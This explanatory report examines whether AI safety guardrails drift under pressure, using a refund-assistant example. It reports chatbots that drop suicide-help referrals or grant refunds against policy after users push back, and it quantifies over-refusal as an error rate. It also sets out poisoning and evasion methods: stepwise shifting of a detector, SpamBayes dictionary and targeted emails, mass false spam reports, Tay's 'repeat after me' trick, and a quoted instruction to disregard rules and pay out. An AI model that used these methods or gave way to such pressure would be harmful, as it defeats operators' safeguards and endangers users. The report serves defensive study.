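# Do learned safety guardrails drift under sustained adversarial or user pushback?

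## What a safety guardrail is and how to tell whether it has drifted

A safety guardrail is any component meant to stop an AI system from producing or doing something prohibited. Chatbots have guardrails, as do agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files or payment systems. Some guardrails are trained on examples or people's ratings, while engineers write others as ordinary code. It is hard to test whether learned guardrails weaken when people repeatedly challenge them, because a guardrail can fail more often without having changed.

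Suppose an online shop's support assistant can issue refunds, but the shop's policy allows none after 30 days. A customer who bought a $620 camera seven weeks ago asks for a refund and is refused. The customer keeps asking, adding more each time about why this case is special.

The first guardrail the customer meets is the model's trained refusal. The model's developer trained it to decline some requests and to follow the shop's instructions, which include the 30-day policy, so it will very probably say no, but training doesn't guarantee that. The shop also runs a screening classifier, a separate model that scores each message for signs of abuse. It scores a polite plea as harmless and lets it through. It would have a better chance of catching the example in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, where a user tells the assistant to disregard its instructions and pay out $1,000.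 In the guide's example, that message goes through model-based classifiers, a moderation service and simple rules such as length limits and blocklists before any refund can start. The guide also recommends that a person approve large refunds.

The last example is a payment limit in code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, describes a rule that permits a refund only if a specific user requests it and the amount is under $500. The system denies any request that no rule permits. Suppose the model agrees to a refund at the eighth request and calls the refund tool for $620. The code compares 620 with 500 and denies the payment, without taking the customer's arguments as input. But the same code would have allowed a refund on a $300 camera at seven weeks, because the rule doesn't include the 30-day limit.

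### Learned or written, frozen or updated

The payment limit is a fixed rule layer, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or denies an action by written rules and does not learn. The trained refusal and the classifier are learned guardrails. Baracaldo (2026) makes the same distinction in *From Alignment to Access Control*, using content moderation as an example. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, but "prevent hateful speech" is too vague for that and needs a trained model, whose verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct.

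Whether a guardrail has drifted is a separate question from whether anyone changes it after release, though people often confuse the two. Many learned guardrails are frozen, meaning the developer trains them once and then leaves them alone, even though "learned" sounds like "still learning". In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a frozen detector and an updating one to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The frozen detector learned from a single month of data, while the other retrains every week on new traffic.

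Written rules can also stay fixed, like a message-length cap that an engineer sets at launch and never changes, or be updated, like a blocklist that a moderator edits by hand every week. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises a product that lets security and compliance staff change the rules on an agent's tools without touching the agent's code. Pressure can therefore change written rules too. If enough customers complain, a manager may raise the refund limit to $1,000. But a person makes that change, and anyone can compare the old and new rules.

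Written rules can also be wrong from the start. In the AWS example, the stated requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the code tests for less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 always fails. A careful reader can see why from one line of the code.

*guardscope* (2026), a survey and measurement of controls on agents, lists both NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit in which developers write out a sequence of checks around the model, and Llama Guard, a model trained to do the screening. Some guardrails mix the two kinds. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a trained model that reads a developer's written policy each time it is used, so the developer can change the policy by editing text. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better.

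The shop's 30-day policy is also a weak mixture. The written rule is clear, but it is in the model's instructions, so its enforcement depends entirely on the model's trained habit of following instructions. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever code could enforce the rule.

### How training sets the decisions

A classifier is a model with many adjustable values, called parameters, that is trained on examples labeled allowed or prohibited. Training repeatedly runs the examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. The trained model gives any new message a score, and the system blocks messages that score above a threshold the developer picks. Because nobody writes down where the boundary between allowed and prohibited messages lies, changing the policy usually means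 retraining, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains.

A language model can also write the examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter that begins with plain-language rules, such as allowing college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of certain restricted chemicals. The model turns these rules into many prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* adds that the developers then translate these into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks before training the filter on them.

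A guardrail has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of prohibited cases it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases it blocks. False alarms are called over-refusal when the model itself declines. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but adds false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of one Anthropic classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Choosing that refusal rate also determined the miss rate.

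A model learns its own refusals during training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. Then it has the model write responses and scores them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Preference tuning is the part of this process that is based on judgements of which responses people liked or disliked.

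The weighting between signals can determine which response training favors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing a refund scores 1 for following policy and 0.2 for user approval, while granting it scores 0 and 0.9. If policy carries 70% of the weight, refusing scores higher, 0.76 to 0.27. If approval carries 70%, granting scores higher, 0.63 to 0.44. Giving approval more weight can therefore lead the model to break the policy even if nobody decided that it should. OpenAI shifted the weight toward approval in roughly this way when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

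### Drift and evasion

Drift is a change over time in how a guardrail decides the same cases, whether it becomes looser or stricter. Evasion means changing the input to get past a guardrail that has not changed. A frozen classifier cannot drift, since it always gives the same message the same score, but its miss rate can still rise. The frozen detector that Piet and colleagues trained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because people had invented new ones. The researchers also call this drift, but they mean that the inputs change while the correct label for each message stays the same.

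A classifier is frozen only if everything it depends on is frozen too. Some lightweight classifiers work from embeddings, the lists of numbers another model uses to represent a text. When the developer updates that model, the embeddings change. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated this by adding small disturbances to the embeddings, and classifiers failed sharply at a shift of only 1% to 2%. At the largest shift, only 36% of high-confidence predictions were right. For practical purposes, a guardrail that fails this way has drifted, even though its own file is unchanged.

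A guardrail can also seem to have drifted just because a user tried many times. Language models choose words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request and then grant it on another try. If an unchanged model wrongly grants a refund in 5% of fresh attempts, and the attempts are independent, a customer who tries ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how common such reversals are for harmless prompts. The experimenters took prompts that a model had refused once and sent each one four more times. The share answered at least once ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

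### The same cases, twice

To test for drift, an evaluator runs a fixed set of prohibited and permitted cases at two different times and reports both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate each time. The evaluator runs each case repeatedly so that random variation is not mistaken for drift. The numbers in the table below are invented. The last column shows what an operator would see by watching only the real attempts that arrive each month.

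| Guardrail | Miss rate, fixed cases, January → July | False-alarm rate, fixed cases, January → July | Miss rate, that month's real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosens | 5% → 12% | 8% → 4% | 6% → 14% |
| Tightens | 5% → 2% | 8% → 15% | 6% → 3% |
| Merely evaded | 5% → 5% | 8% → 8% | 6% → 14% |

The last column alone can't be used to distinguish the guardrail that loosened from the one that attackers learned to evade. This matters because the remedy for loosening is to restore the old settings, while the remedy for evasion is to train on new examples. Attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the prohibited result, also can't be used to distinguish the two problems if the attacks change between measurements.

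Reporting one error rate without the other misleads just as easily. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and the newer system refused 0.05%. The newer system also held up best, of those they tested, against people paid to break it, so the drop in refusals alone would give the false impression that the guardrail had loosened.

*C-Instrument* (2026) compared a model before and after a round of reinforcement learning. On XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts that the project used as its benchmark, over-refusal fell from 22.4% to 12.8% and misses rose from 2.5% to 3.0%. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so that rise amounts to one more miss. On 2,853 prompts from real traffic, misses rose from 14.4% to 21.0%, and they also rose on two other sets. The model had become more permissive, but XSTest barely showed it, because a fixed test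 set can miss drift that its prompts don't cover.

Outsiders can run the test too. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a well-known collection of about 100,000 text snippets with the Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a comment is and that its owners retrain, sometimes without announcing it. The service had marked 21,744 snippets as toxic by 2020 but marked only 11,676 in 2023. The texts were the same, so the classifier had drifted. The comparison doesn't show whether it got worse, because the original labels were the service's own earlier scores and either set could be the more accurate one. No one showed that user pressure caused the change, either. Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the test, since Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December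 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat this loss as a lesson about relying on measurement tools that someone else controls.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, frozen at one version. They also ran the same pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier every week. The classifier stayed constant between public updates, but GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model all changed. When GPT-4.1 began refusing pages about abortion, the researchers reran several pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused one of them 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular rounds, so a single pass had been a poor measure of the model's behavior. Because nearly all encyclopedia pages are permitted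 content, the project can detect over-refusal but provides little evidence about failures to block prohibited content.

### Who pushes, and where

An adversary wants the prohibited result and chooses inputs to get it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks by when they happen. Evasion attacks target a model that has finished training. In poisoning attacks, the attacker feeds chosen examples or ratings to a system that is still learning, to shift its later decisions.

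The refund customer is persistent rather than adversarial, but ordinary insistence can also move a safeguard. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in simulated conversations about suicide. In at least half of their conversations, eight of the chatbots stopped recommending outside help after the user first declined it.

Large numbers of dissatisfied users, unlike attackers, have no plan. Each gives a refusal a thumbs-down and moves on, often without trying again. But if the developer trains on those ratings, the users collectively control the labels, which is the same power a data poisoner wants.

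Pressure from any of these people can act by five routes:

- A classifier that retrains on the traffic it screens can absorb whatever that traffic contains.
- Users' ratings can enter the reward signals and make refusals less likely.
- The text of a conversation can wear down a refusal before the conversation ends.
- An agent can store past episodes and draw on them when a similar request comes back.
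- Developers can respond to complaints or abuse by making the next release looser or stricter.

Retraining, ratings and new releases change the guardrail itself, so the two-time test applies to them directly. Conversation text doesn't change the model's parameters, only its input, which is the whole conversation so far. A refusal that gives way at the twentieth message is therefore strictly a case of evasion, though it looks like drift to the shop, which sees the same refund request throughout. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures this with a post-refusal failure rate, the share of interactions that begin with a refusal and later end in the prohibited act. Stored experience is an intermediate case, because the model stays frozen but the agent consists of the model plus its memory. If the memory fills up with granted refunds, the agent may decide next month's identical request differently.

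## Classifiers that relearn from the traffic they police

A frozen classifier misses more as people find new ways to evade it, so some operators retrain theirs on recent traffic. Some of that traffic comes from the people the operator wants to stop, so they can influence what the classifier learns. Spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch a network for break-ins, had this problem long before chatbots did, and most of the evidence below comes from them.

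### A detector simple enough to solve exactly

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift a simple detector. The detector stores the average of the examples it has learned from and flags any new example further than a distance r from that average. Their examples were web requests converted into long lists of numbers, but the same arithmetic applies to a single number.

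As an invented example, suppose the online shop checks refund requests this way. The last 1,000 requests average $100 and r is $50, so the detector accepts anything from $50 to $150 and flags the rest. A fraudster wants the detector to accept a $250 refund.

Asking for $250 again and again achieves nothing, because the detector learns only from requests it accepts. When it accepts one, it moves its average slightly toward the new amount:

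new average = old average + (new amount − old average) / N

N is the number of requests in the average. The distance r stays fixed because a detector that also learned r would give attackers a second parameter to poison.

The fraudster therefore asks for the largest amount that passes, $150. That raises the average by about 5 cents, so the next request can be for $150.05. Kloft and Laskov prove that no other choice moves the average further in a single step. They measure the attacker's progress as D, the shift of the average in units of r. The fraudster needs D = 2, which would put the average at $200 and the largest refund that passes at $250.

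How many requests this takes depends on what the detector does with old data. If it keeps everything, N grows with every request, so each attack point moves the average less than the one before. The first moves it by r/1,001 and the thousandth by r/2,000. With n original requests and i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The logarithm is the area under the curve 1/x from n to n + i, and the sum always fits beneath that curve. Rearranging gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), which for n = 1,000 and D = 2 is about 6,390 requests. A shift of 3r would take about 19,100, so the number of requests needed rises exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph reached this encouraging result in 2006.

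Keeping everything slows legitimate changes just as much. If the shop starts selling more expensive cameras, its customers' refunds also move the average less and less, and the detector keeps flagging them. Kloft and Laskov conclude that unlimited memory defeats the purpose of updating.

A practical detector drops old data and keeps N fixed at n. Each attack point then moves the average by the same amount, r/n, so the shift after i points is D = i/n. The fraudster now needs only 2,000 requests.

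That formula applies to a detector that removes one average-sized portion of its old data each time. Removing a random old example gives the same result in expectation, and removing the oldest one is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the old example most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In their simulations the shift still grew linearly, and faster when the examples had more dimensions.

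### When ordinary traffic pulls the average back

So far the fraudster has sent every request. Suppose instead that a share v of the requests comes from the fraudster and the rest from ordinary customers, whose refunds still average $100. An attack point pushes D up by 1/n. An ordinary request pulls it back by D/n on average, because the detector's average has moved that far away from what customers usually ask for. The expected change in D with each request is therefore

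[v − (1 − v)D] / n

D starts at zero, so at first there is no pull back. The pull grows with D until it balances the fraudster's push at D = v/(1 − v). For a fraudster who supplies 5% of the requests, this limit is about 0.05r. The expected average gets halfway there after about 730 requests and stays below $102.63 however long the fraudster continues.

| Attacker's share of requests | Where the expected shift levels off | Largest refund that passes |
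|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01r | $150.51 |
| 5% | 0.05r | $152.63 |
| 15% | 0.18r | $158.82 |
| 50% | 1r | $200.00 |
| Two thirds | 2r | $250.00 |

These are expected values, so a lucky fraudster could get further, but not by much. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance, and for a 5% share and a window of 1,000, their formula gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.024r.

The result assumes that the detector starts from clean data, and that the attacker knows the algorithm and the data and can add examples but not alter existing ones. It also assumes that each new example comes from the attacker with the same probability v, and that ordinary traffic keeps the same average throughout. Assuming so much knowledge is cautious, since a real attacker would probably know less and do worse. The assumption about ordinary traffic is harder to accept, because operators update detectors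 when they expect that traffic to change. If customers' refunds rise to $130 before Christmas, the average rises with them, and the fraudster pushes it up further.

The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every ordinary request, which is false once the shift is large. When the average reaches $120, the detector accepts only requests from $70 to $170, so it flags honest refunds of $50 to $70 and stops learning from them. Those refunds had pulled the average down the most, so the attack speeds up without them, and the last rows of the table understate what a fraudster with that much traffic could do.

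### Halting the learning when false alarms rise

Those false alarms are also a warning. Kloft and Laskov propose watching the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and, if it passes a set level α, returning to a safe earlier state and switching updates off for a while. With this safeguard they can drop the assumption that the detector accepts every ordinary request. They need a different one, that ordinary traffic is spread symmetrically around its average in the direction of the attack. The expected shift is then at most

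[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

For v = 5% and α = 0.5%, this comes to 0.058r, compared with 0.053r under the simpler assumptions, so the safeguard keeps nearly all of the earlier protection.

If α is too low, ordinary fluctuations keep the updates switched off almost permanently, and if it is too high, an attack can finish before anything stops it. In their tests the detector began with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and they found it reasonable to halt updates at 0.5%. They suggest holding new data back for a period such as 24 hours to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably before the detector learns from it.

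Halting updates also lets the detector fall behind on new attacks. An attacker who can't push the average far enough to get an attack accepted might still push it far enough to trip the alarm repeatedly and keep the detector from learning.

### The test on real web traffic

To check the formulas, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and sampled 2,950 of them. They also generated 69 attacks from 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

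In the real data, the exploits lay very close to the boundary. To get one accepted, an attacker had to shift the average by only 0.06r to 0.18r, far less than the 2r in the refund example. An attacker who controlled all the incoming training data had to replace between 2% and 35% of a 250-request window.

An attacker who controls only a share v of the traffic needs v to be at least D/(1 + D), which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% for the 20 exploits. Simulated attacks matched these predictions closely. For the exploit furthest from the boundary, where the predicted minimum was 15.2%, the attack failed at a 14% share and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest exploit, where the predicted minimum was 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

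The formula is therefore accurate in this setting, but how much protection it offers depends on how busy the site is. Kloft and Laskov note that supplying a tenth of a popular site's traffic could be very expensive. On a small site that gets a few hundred requests a day, an attacker would need to send only a few dozen a day. For their false-alarm tests, Kloft and Laskov drew ordinary requests repeatedly from a fixed pool of 500, so those tests can't show how the safeguard behaves when ordinary traffic is changing too.

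### Attackers who watch the classifier learn

Later theory deals with classifiers more useful than a running average. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) designed attacks on classifiers that learn from a stream of examples. Attacks that accounted for the streaming did significantly better than attacks that ignored it. They left defenses for future work.

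In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) looked for guarantees against an attacker who sees the classifier after every update and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly. As in the refund case, each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and the attacker must choose it from an allowed set.

Their method gives every state of the classifier a score, λ. Suppose that in every state, whatever example the attacker sends, the present damage plus the expected change in λ is at most some number C. Over a long run, the changes in λ largely cancel, because any rise is either reversed later or remains as a one-time gain. The long-run average damage is then at most C, whatever strategy the attacker uses.

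For the refund detector, let the damage be the shift D, and let λ = nD/(1 − v). The expected change in λ with each request is v/(1 − v) − D. Adding the damage D to this change gives v/(1 − v) in every state, which is the limit that Kloft and Laskov found.

Finding a good λ is difficult for more complicated classifiers. Bose and colleagues found one for averages and for linear classifiers, which score an example by a weighted sum of its features. They then used the guarantee to choose the classifier's settings. One setting, regularization, shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, which limits the attacker much as honest customers do in the refund example.

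They tested the classifiers on pairs of image categories, with the attacker supplying 1% to 5% of the data. None of the three kinds of attack they tried did more damage than the guarantee allowed, but badly chosen settings left a classifier open to attack. They also tried the method on a simple reward model, which turns people's ratings into a training score. They leave deep neural networks to future work, so the guarantees don't extend to the neural classifiers that now screen messages to chatbots.

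### SpamBayes and the one percent

All these limits depend on a cap on how much a single example can change the classifier. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked a classifier without such a cap, SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organization retrains it regularly, for instance every week, on everyone's incoming mail.

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message to label it spam, legitimate or unsure. The attackers in the study could write anything in the body of an email but couldn't choose the headers. The filter always learned their emails as spam, which was the correct label.

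The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. After training on it, the filter associates those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. This drift makes the filter stricter, the opposite of what the refund fraudster wanted. It can still help a spammer, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail may switch the filter off.

In the simplest version, each attack email contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A list of 90,000 words common in online newsgroups worked better because it included slang and frequent misspellings. The researchers trained the filter on 10,000 messages from a public collection based on Enron's email. When 101 attack emails were among them, about 1%, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter.

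In Kloft and Laskov's detector, an attacker with 1% of the data could expect to move the average by only about 0.01r. SpamBayes is far more fragile because one email can change the scores of 90,000 words. A word that had appeared in 20 legitimate messages and no spam would, after the attack, also have appeared in 101 spam messages, so the attacker would have supplied more than four fifths of the evidence about that word. The attacker's influence depends on their share of the data behind a particular decision, which can be much larger than their share of all messages.

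Counting messages also makes the attack look smaller than it was. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect.

A smaller attack can target one expected message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that mentions the rival's company name, products and employees. In a 5,000-message inbox, 300 such emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted messages, even when the attacker guessed only 30% of their words. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

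One of the two defenses Nelson and colleagues tested measures how each message affects the filter before the filter learns from it. They trained small filters with and without the message, compared their mistakes on 50 other emails, and rejected the message if it caused too many additional mistakes. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam, though the test used only 120 ordinary spam messages.

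The same defense failed against the targeted attack. That attack affects a message that hasn't arrived yet, so testing on existing mail doesn't reveal the harm.

The other defense resets the filter's thresholds after each round of training. An attack that raises the scores of legitimate mail tends to raise the scores of spam too, so spam may still score higher and a new threshold could separate the two. Nelson and colleagues found this defense useful against some attacks but limited.

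Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, classifies these attacks, among others, by whether they aim for misses or false alarms and whether they target one input or many.

### Mass reports to Gmail and coordinated flagging

The SpamBayes attackers had to accept the label "spam" for their emails, but many services let users supply labels themselves, through buttons such as "report spam" and "not spam", which makes a filter easier to loosen. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defenses against abuse, Bursztein (2018) writes that advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam to Gmail as legitimate. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

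This is good evidence that people try to poison a major classifier in live use, but much weaker evidence that they succeed, because Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed what Gmail blocked.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. These defenses fit the theory well because they keep v small, in the terms of the refund example. But they work only if accounts are hard to get, and he describes busy black markets where attackers buy accounts and internet addresses to get around usage limits.

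He also recommends running a newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, to see how much has changed before the new one takes over. He advises keeping a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release. Both are forms of the two-time test, and neither requires knowing who sent the bad reports.

Users can also push a classifier to become stricter by reporting legitimate content as abusive. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and says attackers use it to hurt competitors, take revenge or cover their tracks. In his main example, from 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's app stores.

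That campaign attacked a public rating, so it isn't evidence that coordinated reports changed a trained classifier. Mass flagging on social platforms doesn't necessarily change one either. If a platform hides any post that gets 50 complaints, 50 people can get a post hidden without changing how the platform judges the next one. The classifier drifts only if the platform also trains on the complaints as labels, and then similar posts by other people may start to disappear too. Bursztein reports no before-and-after measurement of this effect.

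He advises platforms to judge whether complaints are genuine and combine them with other evidence before penalizing anyone. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it, since attackers sometimes buy fake likes for innocent users to get them punished.

### How much of Tay's failure was learning

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the best-known case of users corrupting an AI system. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist. Learning explains only part of what happened, though people often cite Tay as proof that a system that learns from the public will pick up the public's worst behavior.

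Microsoft gave two different explanations for Tay's inappropriate responses. Its first statement linked them to Tay's learning, according to Ingram (2016) in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*. A spokesperson then told the trade publication eWeek that the cause was "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay’s commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*), which could happen without any learning.

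The skill in question was probably Tay's ability to repeat text. Walker (2016), in the magazine *Reason*, explains that anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it post whatever they typed next. Many of its most offensive tweets were copied from users in this way. The trick would have worked equally well as soon as Tay launched, so these tweets are not evidence of drift.

A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, goes further and argues that Tay hadn't learned its bad behavior at all. It attributes the behavior to a "repeat after me" rule left over from ALICE, an open-source library of scripted chatbot replies. The argument relies on an outsider's reconstruction of how Tay worked, so it is weak evidence about Microsoft's code. If the post is right, much of the scandal came from a written rule rather than a learned component.

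Repetition can't explain all of Tay's offensive remarks, because no one had dictated some of them, including a reply that the Holocaust "was made up". Walker notes that Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from conversations, and eWeek describes it as first parroting users and later generating such remarks itself. That sequence fits learning, but some of the remarks could also have come from material Tay was trained on before its release.

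These accounts don't establish how far Tay drifted. None of them reports how many of the offensive tweets were copies rather than Tay's own, and none compares Tay's early and late answers to the same questions.

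## Language-model guardrails that are updated after release

Freezing a guardrail protects it from poisoning, but a frozen guardrail falls behind new attacks and may not recognize kinds of harm that its training didn't cover. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a commercial guardrail that at first caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, a topic missing from its training.

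Piet and colleagues point out that the chatbot's own safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, because retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. A separate classifier is small enough to retrain every week, and it may not need many real attacks to learn from. *Rapid Response* (2024) introduced the idea of taking a few examples of a new jailbreak, having a language model write many variations, and training a classifier on those.

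### Ten months of jailbreaks in order

To compare a frozen detector with an updated one, Piet and colleagues needed jailbreaks with dates. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. The ordinary requests came from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers couldn't see how often each jailbreak was used, so they estimated usage from 188 archived copies of the site. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, sometimes favoring those with the most votes and sometimes those gaining votes fastest. The dates therefore show when a jailbreak was popular on one website, which is only a rough guide to when attackers used it.

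Both detectors began as the same small language model, trained on a month of human-labeled examples. The one that was retrained every week used self-training, in which each week's version labeled that week's messages without human help, and the next version learned from all the labels so far.

The researchers compared the detectors at equal false-alarm rates, so that neither could catch more jailbreaks simply by blocking more of everything.

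| Detector | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, whole period | Miss rate, last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.1% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Frozen | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A third detector, retrained every week on correct labels, did no better than the self-trained one. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly, with most new ones resembling old ones closely enough for the previous week's detector to label them correctly.

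Self-training worked much less well when the initial detector was poor. When people labeled only the first week of data, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the frozen detector's 2.0%, because it was retrained on its own labeling mistakes. When retrained on correct labels, the same detector missed only 0.2%.

The self-trained detector also failed on attacks unlike any in its training. It was tested on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak. Among those that got a harmful answer from the chatbot, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

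For such cases, the researchers built a second system that tests what a jailbreak does, regardless of what it looks like. When a message gets a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request inside it with ten others and checks whether the chatbot answers those too. This caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. Its false-alarm rate was about 1%, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

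None of this tests poisoning, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. A self-trained detector has the same weakness as the refund detector in the previous section, since it treats whatever it lets through as harmless. An attacker who kept sending messages that only just passed might gradually shift it. How far it shifted would depend partly on the attacker's share of the traffic, but the exact limits for simple detectors don't apply to a neural network.

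### From a missed attack to a new release

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail that it has updated in live use since April 2026. The guardrail is a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that labels each request or exchange as harmful or harmless. Ming and colleagues describe how the updates work. Two of the researchers work for Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so the paper is partly a vendor's account of its own product.

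To find failures in the guardrail, Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. Software also searches live traffic for new topics by measuring how far each message is from the ten most similar training examples. It groups the most unusual messages and passes any group of 30 or more to the staff. Outsiders can influence the process most easily through this search, because anyone who can use a customer's chatbot can send 30 unusual messages.

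**Labeling.** Staff decide whether the group shows a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. An outsider supplies only text and has to fool a person to get it mislabeled, whereas spammers supplied labels themselves when they reported their own mail to Gmail as legitimate. Confirming a threat and preparing the examples takes about two hours.

Language models then use the examples to write about 4,000 new ones, half harmful and half harmless. If the new topic is gambling, for example, the harmless half also mentions gambling, for instance by discouraging it, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block every mention of the topic. An attacker gains little by sending thousands of copies of a message, because the pipeline doesn't train on raw traffic. But if staff misjudge the original 30 examples, the error spreads to thousands of new ones.

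Another model checks the new examples, and the current guardrail classifies each one eight times. The pipeline keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. It then trains a new guardrail on everything kept so far, starting from the original base model rather than the previous guardrail, so Sangfor can discard a bad version without carrying its errors forward.

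**Testing against a fixed set.** The pipeline gives the new version an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of harmful messages the guardrail catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. The new version passes if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any older one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the pipeline writes new training examples. If it fails for any other reason, the pipeline trains it further and tests it again. After a second failure, people take over.

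This test would catch a sudden loss but could miss a slow one, because it compares each version only with the one before. A guardrail that lost four points on an old threat in each of five releases would pass every time and end up 20 points worse. Comparing each version with the first one that handled the threat would catch the cumulative loss.

**Release and rollback.** If a new version passes, it replaces the current one and begins screening live traffic, where the search for failures starts again. Sangfor can return to the previous version if the new one performs badly.

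A full round takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the pipeline dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples don't handle well.

Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the threats. After the sixth update, the guardrail's score on each of the five earlier threats was within 0.6 points of its score when it first learned to handle that threat. Its scores rose slightly on five of six general safety tests and fell by 0.2 points on the other.

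The evidence on false alarms is thinner. They report them separately for only two threats, and only on test cases related to those threats:

| Threat | Share of harmful cases caught, before → after | False-alarm rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
| Harmful requests presented as role-play | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

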